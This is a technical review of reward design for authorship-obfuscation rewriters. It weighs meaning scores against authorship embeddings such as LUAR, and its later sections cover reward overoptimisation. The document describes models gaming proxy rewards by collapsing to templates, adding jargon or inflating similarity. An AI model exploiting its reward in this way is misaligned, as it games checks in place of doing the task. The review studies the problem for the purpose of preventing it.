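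Rewarding a system for changing style and keeping cosine similarity high does not particularly encourage it to reverse a sentence's meaning, but it penalizes reversals very little. Adding a "not" to the polar bear headline would lower TAROT's reward by 0.05, while the faithful paraphrase lowers it by 0.14. At the average scores of Keep It Private's best models, a 0.04 loss in similarity (the gap between the "withhold" and "administer" sentences) lowers that paper's reward about as much as a 0.015 loss in LUAR distance. Keep It Private uses a different embedding model from Frias's, so the exact figure would differ.

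The words at risk may also be part of an author's style. Some people write "must" where others write "should", or "about forty" where others give the exact figure. If an authorship model detects these habits, changing them raises the authorship reward and barely lowers the meaning reward.

If two rewrites of the same original differ only in a "not", a good embedding model will usually score the faithful one slightly higher. Over thousands of comparisons, that small difference could train the rewriting model to keep the "not". But sampled rewrites rarely differ in just one way. If one makes light edits and loses a "not", and another rewords everything faithfully, the first may well get the higher meaning score. Training then favors light edits, whether or not they keep the "not".

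This helps explain how a score can be good enough for comparing systems but still be a poor training reward. The GTE model's similarities correlate at 0.84 with human ratings in Cao's data, even though it fails a quarter of the simple negation tests. The rated pairs range from unrelated to equivalent, and a model can score most of that range correctly by recognizing whether the two texts share a subject. A comparison of systems also averages over many texts, so occasional reversals of meaning matter little if every system makes about as many.

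Training depends on much finer distinctions, because all the rewrites of one comment are usually about the right subject and differ mainly in the details that cosine similarity measures worst. Training also makes high-scoring rewrites more common, including those that score well only because the embedding doesn't reflect an error. An error rate measured on ordinary paraphrases can therefore underestimate how often the score is wrong on a trained rewriter's output.

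### Entailment models

Instead of cosine similarity, AuthorMix's reward uses an entailment score that checks whether the original and the rewrite imply each other. A one-way check could miss a weakened obligation, because "you must report it" arguably implies "you should report it", but not the reverse.

The human check in *Sentence Smith* is good evidence for this approach. In pairs that the entailment model rated as very likely contradictions, the meaning had almost always changed. Li and colleagues checked only those pairs, so their result doesn't show how many changes in meaning the model missed.

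Frias's results are less encouraging. An entailment model used instead of cosine similarity reached an AUROC of 0.83 on the first set of altered instructions but only 0.53 on the second. The second set had just ten faithful rewrites, and the interval for its AUROC runs from 0.36 to 0.71, so the model could be useless or moderately helpful. Anyone training on such a score would need to test it on texts like those the rewriter will produce.

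### Question answering

Another approach generates questions from the original, answers them from both the original and the rewrite, and compares the answers. If the rewrite keeps the content, the answers should match however much the wording changes. *A Multifaceted Framework to Evaluate Evasion, Content Preservation, and Misattribution* (Altakrori, Scialom and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to authorship obfuscation, using a program called QuestEval. In the paper's table, ROUGE-1 counts shared words. A* makes small edits to change how often three-character sequences occur, and the BERT method replaces random words.

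| Text | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.678 |
| Mutant-X | 0.902 | 0.976 | 0.555 |
| A* | 0.906 | 0.966 | 0.582 |
| BERT word replacement | 0.848 | 0.965 | 0.599 |
| Back-translation | 0.704 | 0.958 | 0.620 |

QuestEval reverses BERTScore's ranking of the four methods. Altakrori and colleagues read some of the back-translated sentences and found that they kept the content in different words, which supports QuestEval's ranking. But the sample had only about 42 sentences per version, and nobody formally rated how much content survived. Unedited text also scores only 0.678 on QuestEval, so the program often fails to recover its own answers.

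QuestEval did worse in a later study. In *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025), five law students rated whether simplified French insurance clauses kept their legal meaning. QuestEval's correlation with the ratings was −0.05, compared with 0.13 for Sentence-BERT similarity, 0.46 for BERTScore and 0.74 for a model trained on such ratings. These figures are rough because the students agreed poorly with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10).

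Newer question-answering measures use large language models to write and answer the questions. *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) is designed to help people decide whether to trust a translation into a language they can't read. It translates the text back into English, answers roughly three questions per sentence from both the original and the back-translation, and measures the word overlap between the answers. With planted errors, the score was 0.815 for misspellings and 0.496 for changes of meaning. A meaning reward also needs to be lower for changes of meaning than for misspellings. When judging whether to accept real translations, *AskQE* agreed with experts 76% of the time, compared with 69% for the best competing measure.

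About a quarter of AskQE's questions ask for an amount or extent, so the method should detect some of the changed numbers that cosine similarity misses. It had trouble with changes of intensity, such as "small" to "very small", so it might also miss a change from "must" to "should". On real translation errors, its average score fell only from 0.736 for the mildest category to 0.688 for critical errors. Other differences between two rewrites could easily hide a gap that small.

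The choice of questions introduces more noise. Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* that the questions could change from run to run even when the program always picked the most likely next word. Showing the question writer the competing translations made the results steadier, because the questions then targeted the differences between them. A training program could do the same with each group of rewrites it samples, but it would need several more model calls per group.

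### Language-model judges

A language model can also compare the two texts directly, which works well for short answers. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) cites 98% agreement between language-model judges and people, and reports that a judge with 4 billion parameters differed from one with 235 billion by only 1.4% on average. The smaller judge is small enough to use in training. But checking every claim in a 250-word comment is harder than deciding that "Poland" and "The early Polish state" are the same answer.

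The evidence on longer texts is mixed. Fernandes and colleagues tested how often a method chose the literary translation that experts preferred. Without a human translation for comparison, GPT-4o chose it 57% of the time with questions written for the competing translations, and 41% of the time when it graded the translations directly. On a second collection, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with direct grading in all three languages, for example 62% against 52% for German. These models are from 2024, and current ones are much stronger, but the reversal suggests that neither method is reliably better.

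Careful design can remove some of a judge's biases. *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica* (2026) adjusted GPT-5-Chat's instructions until its scores followed human judgements on held-out rewrites, so that fluent wording wouldn't outweigh lost information. *PTEB* (2025) used the same model to write paraphrases and to judge them, then checked the ratings with three other models in case the first favored its own paraphrases. All three also rated the paraphrases as close in meaning to the originals.

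Tied scores are also a problem for training. When Fernandes and colleagues used language models to grade answers, many answers got a 4. If all the rewrites in a group get a 4, the rewriter learns nothing about meaning from that group. Having the judge choose between two rewrites would break many of these ties, but Fernandes and colleagues also found that the order of the candidates could affect the result, so the program would have to run each comparison in both orders. Frias suggests using judges only for the kinds of change they have been shown to catch, but has not yet tested this.

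## Does an authorship embedding measure authorship?

LUAR was trained only to identify texts from the same account. Such an embedding can reflect anything that helps tell accounts apart, including topic and the use of capital letters. An obfuscation system trained against LUAR relies on the assumptions that distance in this embedding means a change of style and that the same change would defeat an attacker who uses a different method.

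### What LUAR learned from Reddit

LUAR builds a profile from short excerpts of text. In training, it takes 32 tokens in a row from each of up to 16 consecutive texts by one author. Sentence-BERT turns each excerpt into 768 numbers, and an attention layer combines information across the excerpts. The network then keeps the largest value of each of the 768 features across all excerpts, and a final layer reduces the result to 512 numbers.

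An excerpt of 32 tokens is about 25 words, too short to show how someone builds an argument or a paragraph. It does show the words themselves and habits that appear in almost every sentence, such as capitals and punctuation.

Rivera Soto and colleagues trained LUAR on profiles containing a random number of texts, chosen with a formula that favors large profiles. By that formula, about 60% of the training profiles contain 13 or more texts, and fewer than 1% contain four or fewer. TAROT's reward compares one review with one rewrite, which is much less text than LUAR usually had in training.

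To find out whether LUAR works on unfamiliar kinds of writing, Rivera Soto and colleagues trained separate versions on Reddit comments, Amazon reviews and fan fiction. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the right author's other writing was among the eight closest matches. The last row is for a simple program that compares word counts, weighted using the same kind of text as the test.

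| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on Amazon | Tested on fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 65.6 | 68.9 | 41.6 |
| Amazon | 23.7 | 82.5 | 36.4 |
| Fan fiction | 12.1 | 28.9 | 50.9 |
| Word counts | 10.3 | 31.6 | 31.4 |

The Reddit version transfers well, reaching more than 80% of the specialist's score on both other sources, but the fan-fiction version transfers badly. Rivera Soto and colleagues suggest that topic is part of the reason. Matching texts by word counts, which mostly reflect topic, identifies few authors on Reddit, so a model trained there has to learn something else. On fan fiction, the same method identifies 31% of them, so a model can identify many authors by learning characters' names, which don't help it recognize Amazon reviewers.

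The number of training authors matters too. When trained on 100,000 Reddit authors instead of a million, the Reddit version scored 36.7% on fan fiction, about the same as the Amazon version, which was also trained on 100,000. But raising the number of Amazon reviewers to 500,000 added only about two points. Rivera Soto and colleagues conclude that authorship models are not universal in general.

LUAR is still a strong attacker. In *Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification* (2025), it beat six other neural models on Reddit and Amazon. *Layered Insights* (2025) improves its transfer with a variant that uses every layer of the network instead of only the last. After training on Reddit and fan fiction, the variant found 69.4% of Amazon reviewers, compared with 53.5% for LUAR.

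### Removing content, then removing style

Wang and colleagues, in *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, tested what LUAR responds to by removing content from its training texts. They masked every noun, main verb, adjective and adverb, nearly half of all tokens, and trained new versions on what was left. These versions identified authors almost as well as versions trained on the full text. Masking only nouns made very little difference, and masking only proper names improved the fan-fiction version on all three sources.

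So a model can recognize authors without most of the content words. But this doesn't show that the ordinary LUAR ignores those words, because a model trained with them may still use them.

The second experiment changed the style and tried to keep the content. A paraphrasing program rewrote each author's texts, and Wang and colleagues discarded the half of the paraphrases that kept the least meaning, as measured by BERTScore. They then searched for the author with LUAR and with Sentence-BERT. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right author always comes first.

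| Source | LUAR, original | LUAR, paraphrased | Sentence-BERT, original | Sentence-BERT, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.263 | 0.026 | 0.043 | 0.026 |
| Amazon | 0.266 | 0.025 | 0.165 | 0.069 |
| Fan fiction | 0.325 | 0.139 | 0.203 | 0.167 |

LUAR lost 90% of its score on Reddit, which is hard to explain if it mainly recognizes topics. Paraphrases that stayed closer to the original meaning were no easier to trace than the others. Wang and colleagues conclude that LUAR encodes mostly style and a little topic. However, a paraphraser may also standardize capitals and punctuation, so this experiment can't separate those habits from deeper ones such as sentence structure.

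On paraphrased text from Amazon and fan fiction, Sentence-BERT identified authors better than LUAR did, although it wasn't trained to recognize them. Paraphrasing had removed most of what LUAR uses but left the subject matter, which another attacker could use to identify the author.

### Training a model to ignore the topic

Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, changed the training examples so that topic would no longer help identify the author. Suppose Ann comments in a thread about bicycle brakes. The positive example is something Ann wrote elsewhere, and the negative example is Ben's reply in the same thread. A model that matches topics will put Ann's comment closer to Ben's reply, which is wrong, so training pushes it towards other clues. Wegmann and colleagues compared this method with a looser topic control, which used broad domain labels instead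 of conversations, and with no topic control at all.

The test sets style against content. In an invented example, a model is given the formal request "Would you be able to assist me?" and must pick the more similar of two sentences, a formal one on another subject or "can u help me??". A model that measures style should pick the formal sentence, and one that measures content will pick "can u help me??". Training with negatives from the same conversation gave the best results.

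A newer model, StyleDistance, learns from synthetic texts that say the same thing in different styles. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compares it with LUAR, Wegmann's model and 37 others on 96 datasets. Two of the three researchers had led the work on LUAR and on Wegmann's model. Scores below are out of 100. The second column shows how often a model matches a text to one in the same style rather than one with the same content. The last two columns give verification scores, where guessing gives 50, first for pairs where topic is a useful clue and then for pairs where it isn't.

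| Model | Finding authors | Style over content | Verification, topic helps | Verification, topic doesn't help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR (Reddit) | 75.7 | 20.8 | 86.8 | 61.1 |
| STAR | 67.0 | 23.9 | 88.4 | 58.3 |
| Wegmann's model | 45.9 | 33.8 | 79.4 | 65.6 |
| StyleDistance | 49.6 | 44.0 | 75.5 | 62.2 |

LUAR is the best of the four at finding authors and the worst at matching texts by style rather than content. A general-purpose sentence embedding, all-mpnet-base-v2, scores 14.6 on matching by style, not far below LUAR, and 49.0 on finding authors, about the same as the two models designed to ignore topic. People differ in what they write about, so a model that ignores topic loses useful evidence of authorship.

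These results look less favorable to LUAR than Wang's, but the tests measure different things. Style-over-content tests often use broad styles such as formality, while LUAR was trained to tell individuals apart. Wang and colleagues found that training it on more authors made it better at recognizing individuals and worse at recognizing broad styles. The verification columns are closer to what an attacker does. There, LUAR's score drops by 26 points on the second set, where topic no longer helps, and the score of Wegmann's model drops by 14. The second set may also be harder for other reasons, but topic probably explains much of the difference between the two models.

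Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) show in *Style or Content?* why ordinary accuracy scores don't reveal the problem. They trained a classifier to tell two English translations of the Bible apart, using different passages from each. It scored 94.9% on a test that also used different passages, but 55.3%, close to guessing, on a test that used the same passages from both. A classifier trained on shared passages scored 86.7% on that second test, so the difference in style could be learned, but the first classifier had relied on an easier clue.

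*Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) reports a similar effect with scientific abstracts. A style classifier's accuracy fell from 53.2% on real abstracts to 31.0% on style-neutral versions with the same content, which is still far above chance.

No current method removes topic completely. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026), a study of 40,000 authors, used embeddings designed to separate topic from style but still warns that its author models may partly encode topic. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) tries separate networks for style and content because a single network usually mixes them. Style and topic may not be fully distinct to begin with. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) cites earlier work finding that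 many style features supposed to be independent of topic vary with it.

### What the authorship reward pays for

If LUAR responds to topic, a rewrite can increase its authorship reward by changing what the text is about. Leaving out a film's title or turning a complaint about brakes into a general remark about bicycles may move the embedding away from the author's. The same edit lowers the meaning reward, so the two rewards conflict on those words.

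Sentence-BERT's scores fell when Wang and colleagues paraphrased the texts, which suggests that a meaning embedding also contains some style. A rewrite in a new style would therefore lose some meaning reward even if it preserved the meaning perfectly.

It is unclear how much a model can raise its reward for removing authorship by changing a text's content. In Wang's paraphrases, losing more meaning did not make an author noticeably harder to find, which suggests that the gain is small. But that paraphraser was not trained to lower LUAR similarity, and a model that was may behave differently.

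An embedding with topic control should reward changes to the content less. It would be a weaker attacker than LUAR, but that matters less in a reward, because a faithful rewrite has to keep the topic anyway. LUAR can still serve as the attacker in tests of the finished system.

An authorship embedding can also reward surface edits that don't work against other attribution tools. In Bao and Carpuat's test, tidying case and spacing cut the LUAR attacker's top-eight hit rate from 93% to 30% but did not affect the character-based verifier's results. Capitals and spacing are clues to identity, and someone hiding their authorship should change them. But these edits barely affect the meaning score, so they are among the easiest ways to earn reward. Training can converge on them long before it finds a harder change, such as restructuring sentences, that would also work against the verifier.

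### Student posts and four kinds of attacker

Li and colleagues, who rewrite student forum posts for release, provide a useful test of whether protection against LUAR extends to other attackers. Their system uses prompts and does no training against LUAR:

1. Language models reduce each post to bullet points and to a template with the academic content blanked out.
2. The program finds 20 posts in a similar style and divides them into five groups, keeping each student's posts in a single group.
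3. A language model writes one candidate from each group of examples. The program picks the candidate whose StyleDistance embedding is closest to the average of the five, after adding a little random noise.

The attacker has other posts by every student and ranks the students by how likely each is to have written the rewrite. The score is the mean reciprocal rank divided by the value expected from random ranking, so 1 means no better than chance. With 6,231 students, chance is about 0.0015, so a score of 35 means a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.05. Each cell below gives the score on the original posts, then on the rewrites. The last attacker uses features such as function words, punctuation and sentence length.

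| Source | LUAR | Wegmann's model | Hand-built features |
|---|---|---|---|
| University forum | 70.3 → 35.5 | 10.2 → 7.9 | 6.2 → 5.9 |
| Online courses | 200.1 → 87.6 | 88.1 → 35.7 | 15.3 → 11.4 |
| Stack Exchange | 123.5 → 55.4 | 22.9 → 9.5 | 31.4 → 12.4 |

On Stack Exchange, all three scores fell by 55% to 61%. On the university forum, LUAR's score halved, but the score based on hand-built features fell by only 6%, less than it varied between runs. Protection against LUAR therefore carried over well to the other attackers on Stack Exchange but hardly at all on the university forum. LUAR remained the strongest of the three throughout, so it is a demanding test, but passing it guarantees little protection against the other two.

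Li and colleagues also tried an attacker that ignores style and compares posts using all-mpnet-base-v2. In this test, the attacker chose only among students with a similar style. On Stack Exchange, LUAR's score fell from 12.5 to 7.3 after rewriting, while the meaning-based attacker's score fell only from 14.9 to 14.2. The meaning-based attacker had the highest average score against the rewrites on all three sources, though its lead was small on the other two. Each student tends to post about the same courses, and a faithful rewrite keeps those topics.

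A large language model can use content in the same way. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) gave Anthropic's Opus 5.5 only the topics of 34 recent papers on language processing and asked who worked on them. The model named one of a paper's authors 12% of the time from five keywords and 53% of the time from the title and abstract, and it was more accurate with the full text. Academic papers are an extreme case because few people work on each problem, but topic could also help identify someone who always posts about one rare illness or one small town.

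### Moving away without getting lost in the crowd

Even with a perfect style embedding, a rewrite can be far from the original text and still be easy to trace to its author. Suppose the embedding has two dimensions, and Ann's profile and original text both lie at an angle of 0°. Four other authors lie at 20°, 25°, 30° and 35°, and none lie on Ann's other side.

- **Rewrite X** moves 60° away from the others, to −60°. Its authorship reward is 1 − cos 60° = 0.50. Ann is still the closest author, at 60°, and the next is 80° away.
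- **Rewrite Y** moves 25° towards the others. Its reward is only 1 − cos 25° = 0.09, but all four are now closer to it than Ann is.

The usual reward is more than five times higher for X than for Y, even though an attributor would identify Ann as the author of X and rank Y last of five texts as a match for her.

With 512 dimensions, many more directions are at right angles to every candidate's profile. Suppose a text has similarities of 1, 0.8 and 0.6 to three authors, and a rewrite moves it 60° in one of these directions. This multiplies every similarity by cos 60°, giving 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The reward is again 0.50, but the ranking hasn't changed. Adding a habit that none of the candidates has, such as putting capitals in the middle of words, could have roughly this effect and so fool a verifier but not an attributor.

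Ma and colleagues use an objective that takes the crowd into account. Their system, AAST, summarizes each post, has a language model write four new versions from the summary, and discards the two closest to the original in style. It then chooses versions to minimize

0.6 × similarity to the same person's other rewritten posts − 0.4 × mean similarity to the eight nearest other people

If we use Ann's profile in place of the other rewritten posts and the four neighbors in place of the eight, X scores 0.28 and Y scores 0.15. Lower is better, so this rule selects Y.

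### When an attacker pools many posts

AAST also makes its choices for a whole collection of posts at once. Keep It Private and TAROT score each rewrite separately, so they can't detect a faint habit that survives in every one. Such a habit is easier to detect when posts are averaged. If each post contains the same weak clue plus random variation, averaging 16 posts keeps the clue and cuts the variation to a quarter.

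The next table shows how often each attacker ranked the right person among the top eight of 250 Reddit users, where guessing gives 3.2%. Each attacker matched one set of a person's posts with another, and both sets were rewritten except in the rows for originals. The second attacker counts short sequences of characters and words. The AAST figures are for the version that uses the language model Phi-4.

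| Attacker | Text | 1 post (%) | 8 posts (%) | 16 posts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR | Originals | 45.6 | 100 | 100 |
| LUAR | Keep It Private | 17.6 | 86.4 | 97.8 |
| LUAR | AAST | 3.6 | 31.8 | 60.7 |
| Sequence counts | Originals | 28.0 | 70.4 | 79.2 |
| Sequence counts | Keep It Private | 11.6 | 38.0 | 64.3 |
| Sequence counts | AAST | 6.4 | 15.6 | 22.4 |

With one post, AAST reduces LUAR's accuracy almost to chance. With 16 posts, LUAR again identifies most of the users, even though AAST uses LUAR to choose its rewrites. A test on single posts would have missed nearly all of this risk.

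The attribution objective didn't use the sequence counts, though AAST uses a similar measure of character overlap to choose between versions with nearly equal scores. AAST's advantage over Keep It Private at 16 posts is even larger against this attacker, so its protection isn't specific to LUAR. When Ma and colleagues removed the step that considers the whole collection, users became easier to identify as the number of posts grew, while the scores for meaning and grammar hardly changed.

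Writing from a summary can lose meaning. On single posts, AAST scored 55.1 on entailment, compared with 65.4 for Keep It Private, although it scored much higher on acceptability, at 94.7 against 63.2. Ma and colleagues also warn that moving towards the crowd may lead an attacker to link the rewritten posts to one of the neighbors, who had nothing to do with them, and that this is most dangerous in a small community.

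## What happens as optimisation pressure rises

Training a rewriter against a score changes the texts being scored, so the score may become less reliable as training goes on. Chatbot developers met this problem earlier with reward models, networks that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this problem in a controlled experiment.

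### A gold score and its proxy

Collecting human ratings throughout training would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model, without using those scores in training.

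They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The alternative was PPO without a KL penalty. Either way, the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. Two formulas fit the gold scores:

best of n: gold = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold = d × (α − β × log d)

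Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting model. The constant α reflects how fast quality improves early on, and β reflects how strongly further optimisation reduces that gain. Gold scores are scaled so that the starting model scores 0 and one unit is one standard deviation. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 (invented values, since the paper shows the real ones only in graphs). The peak is then at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. The gold score is 1 at the peak and 0.75 at both d = 1 (the best of about six answers) and d = 3 (the best of about 22,000). The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

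Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it still held up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more labels gave higher peaks. A language model five times the size peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, so a safe limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

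Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because of answers unlike any that the proxy learned from. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the proxy's training data, but that stops being true at some length the data never reached. Embedding models have the same problem with text such as "haLF", which few people write. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall, because if the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise of equal variance, the gold score would keep rising, half as fast as the proxy score.

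The curves are averages over many prompts, and scores on a single prompt can be erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, and the gold model scored it higher than the sponge, which shows that this substitute for human judgement also makes mistakes.

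### Later work on the shape of the curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4's preferences replace the gold score. So DPO can still over-optimise, even though it has no separate reward model.

How true quality changes as optimisation pressure rises depends on the proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every output too high by the same amount. It still ranks the outputs correctly, so optimising it does no harm. Harm depends on whether the errors favour the outputs that optimisation makes more common. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which true quality rises and then falls, falls and then rises, or falls from the start.

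*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model whose accuracy fell almost immediately during GRPO training on legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. By the end, accuracy on a larger set had dropped by 43 percentage points, and the answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. The KL divergence at step 45 was only about 0.007, which would be tiny on Gao's scale. But training software often reports KL divergence per token, and the figure for a whole answer could be hundreds of times larger.

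Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer can safely optimise with a given amount of preference data. In their theory, the attainable gain grows in proportion to

√ min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed. Raising K well beyond log M brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Extra data helps slowly: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M only from 2.5 to 3.6. In their experiments, the peak gold score followed this pattern closely, although a plain logarithm fit about as well for the smallest proxy. They tested selection and reweighting of sampled answers, and leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

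The rule gives no budget for an embedding reward because there is no obvious value of M to put into the formula. Sentence-BERT and LUAR learned from many text pairs, but none compared a good rewrite with a bad one.

### Teaching a model Tibetan

The most favourable results for an embedding reward come from tasks with reference texts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write headlines for Tibetan news. Ordinary fine-tuning makes the model imitate reference texts token by token, which can damage skills it already has (the "alignment tax" in the title).

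Training began with fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, so that the model could produce usable text at all. The program then had the model write eight outputs for each new input and scored them against the reference with a sentence encoder. The encoder had learned from Chinese–Tibetan sentence pairs and stayed fixed. If s is the cosine similarity to the reference, the reward is

similarity reward = (s − τ) ÷ (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

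total = 1.5 × similarity reward + 1 if the output keeps to one language

The threshold τ is roughly the similarity the model reached after the first stage. If τ is 0.56, an output with a similarity of 0.78 gets a similarity reward of 0.5 and a total of 1.75. Outputs below the threshold all get the same reward, so the model doesn't learn from differences between poor attempts, where the encoder's scores may be mostly noise.

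The table compares the result with the first stage alone and with fine-tuning on all the data. BLEU and ROUGE-L measure shared wording with the reference, here on a scale of 0 to 100. GPT-5.2, the judge, compared the last two models' outputs without knowing which model wrote which. The Chinese reading test measures whether the models kept their older skills.

| Measure | First stage | Embedding reward | Full fine-tuning |
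|---|---|---|---|
| Translation: BLEU | 39.5 | 45.2 | 60.1 |
| Translation: similarity | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Translation: judge's preference | – | 33.5% | 59.2% |
| Translation: reading test | – | 47.0 | 41.8 |
| Headlines: ROUGE-L | 22.0 | 25.3 | 31.0 |
| Headlines: similarity | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Headlines: judge's preference | – | 51.2% | 35.1% |
| Headlines: reading test | – | 45.1 | 44.2 |

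The embedding reward improved both headline writing and translation. The gains in BLEU and ROUGE-L are good evidence of this because neither measure was part of the reward. The judge preferred the headlines from the model trained on the reward, and a headline can be good in many different wordings, but for translation the judge preferred full fine-tuning by a wide margin. When Zhang and colleagues trained both translation models on 1,000 headlines, the embedding-reward model had a slightly higher similarity score (0.57 against 0.55) and almost the same ROUGE-L.

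"Without alignment tax" is an overstatement, because the model's average prediction error on unrelated Chinese text rose from 2.61 to 2.85. Full fine-tuning raised it more, to 3.25. No people judged the outputs.

The fine-tuned model also reached a higher similarity than the model rewarded for similarity. The reinforcement learning used one pass over the data and a learning rate one-fortieth of the fine-tuning rate, so it stopped well short of the highest scores available. Some of the rewarded model's good behaviour may come from this light optimisation pressure, and the study doesn't show what a longer run would have done.

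The results depended heavily on the language rule. Because the encoder handles both languages, a Chinese word in a Tibetan sentence may barely lower the similarity score, and without the rule the model often mixed the two. In a version that also rewarded BLEU, removing the rule cut similarity from 0.62 to 0.23. Zhang and colleagues call the rule a hard constraint, but their formula only adds a bonus for following it. With τ at 0.56, a mixed-language output with a similarity of 0.95 gets a reward of 1.33, more than the 1.14 for a purely Tibetan output with a similarity of 0.60.

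### Resembling a whole collection

*DP-RFT* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is designed to produce synthetic documents that resemble a private collection, such as medical abstracts, without showing the private texts to the language model. The reward is each synthetic document's average similarity to all the private documents, with noise added when the privacy setting requires it.

If every embedding has length 1, a new document's average cosine similarity to the collection equals its dot product with the collection's average embedding. The reward is therefore highest when the document's embedding points in the same direction as that average, whatever the prompt asks for, and a model could earn the highest reward by writing the same typical abstract every time.

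To prevent this kind of gaming, Xu and colleagues give the similarity reward only if GPT-4o rates the document highly enough for following its prompt and, for abstracts and news articles, if the length is close to the one requested. Otherwise the reward is zero. They tested the check by removing it. The last two columns below show how often two small language models correctly predicted the next token of a real abstract after training on the synthetic ones.

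| Source of the abstracts | Similarity to private abstracts | GPT-2 (%) | BERT-small (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator before training | 0.44 | 33.0 | 16.9 |
| Full reward | 0.47 | 38.3 | 17.5 |
| No prompt check | 0.56 | 36.9 | 16.3 |

Without the check, similarity rose but usefulness fell. The private abstracts have an average similarity of 0.54 to one another, and the unchecked model's abstracts scored higher than that against the collection. A score above the level of genuine text is a useful warning sign that requires no human ratings. The unchecked abstracts were still much better training material for GPT-2 than those from the untrained generator.

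The story-writing system in *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* shows the same sign. The paper retrained a GTE sentence encoder on author labels, which widened the gap between same-author and different-author pairs from 0.06 to 0.41. The encoder's score made up 60% of the reward for an 8-billion-parameter story generator. A language model's rating of the story made up another 30%, and the remaining 10% depended on the story's length and whether it had a proper ending.

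On the paper's final scale, a score of 1 means a similarity that only a quarter of genuine same-author pairs exceed. Stories in the style of Jane Austen averaged 0.98, so most of them must have been closer to the reference passage than two passages by the same novelist usually are to each other. The best untrained model averaged 0.52. But the judge that provided the training reward also scored the test, and the generator's prompt included a passage by the author. The researchers warn that the judge's scores may still depend on shared words and subjects, because it started as a search model. They add that using only 50 plots can encourage repeated structures, such as similar openings. No human readers compared the stories with the real author's work.

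### A collapse the average reward did not reveal

Krishnan and Evans (2025) describe such a training run step by step in *RLNVR*. They trained a half-billion-parameter model to write social-media posts about news articles. For each new post, the program multiplies its similarity to every past post by that past post's success with readers, and uses the highest result as the reward. Penalties discourage faults such as copying the prompt.

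For about the first 80 steps, the model wrote varied posts, and rewards in one group of eight ranged from 0.21 to 0.48. Between steps 80 and 100, the posts became more similar, and rewards in a typical group ranged from 0.35 to 0.38. After step 100, all eight posts in each group were identical, each consisting of the article's title followed by its link.

The average reward was 0.36 in both groups just described, so the problem would have shown up in the spread of rewards within each group but not in a graph of the average. Krishnan and Evans suggest that the model settled on this template because it avoided penalties. Once all eight posts are identical, their advantages are zero, so the reward no longer pushes the model away from the template.

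Krishnan and Evans's fixes caused new problems. After they penalised similarity between posts, the model repeated phrases within a post. When several penalties could apply at once, their total outweighed the reward for a good post, and the model began to echo its instructions. They then cut the penalties by 60% to 75% and recommended stopping training before the collapse. These observations come from one small model, without human ratings.

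### Near one text, far from another

A translation reward based on similarity to a reference is highest for the reference itself. This limit is safe because the reference is a good translation. The model can't copy the reference, since it never sees it. Further optimisation can still exploit errors that the encoder misses, but only in texts that the encoder places close to a good translation.

In obfuscation, the model has read the text it should stay close to and could copy it, so the authorship reward has to push its output away from the original. That reward doesn't specify a target style, so both a different author's style and gibberish can satisfy it.

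A text can be far from the original in many more ways than it can be close to it. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√512, or 0.044. About 98% of directions therefore have a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1 with any given text's embedding and would earn a distance reward of at least 0.9. Hardly any have a cosine above 0.9. Real embeddings cluster much more than random directions do, but the imbalance remains.

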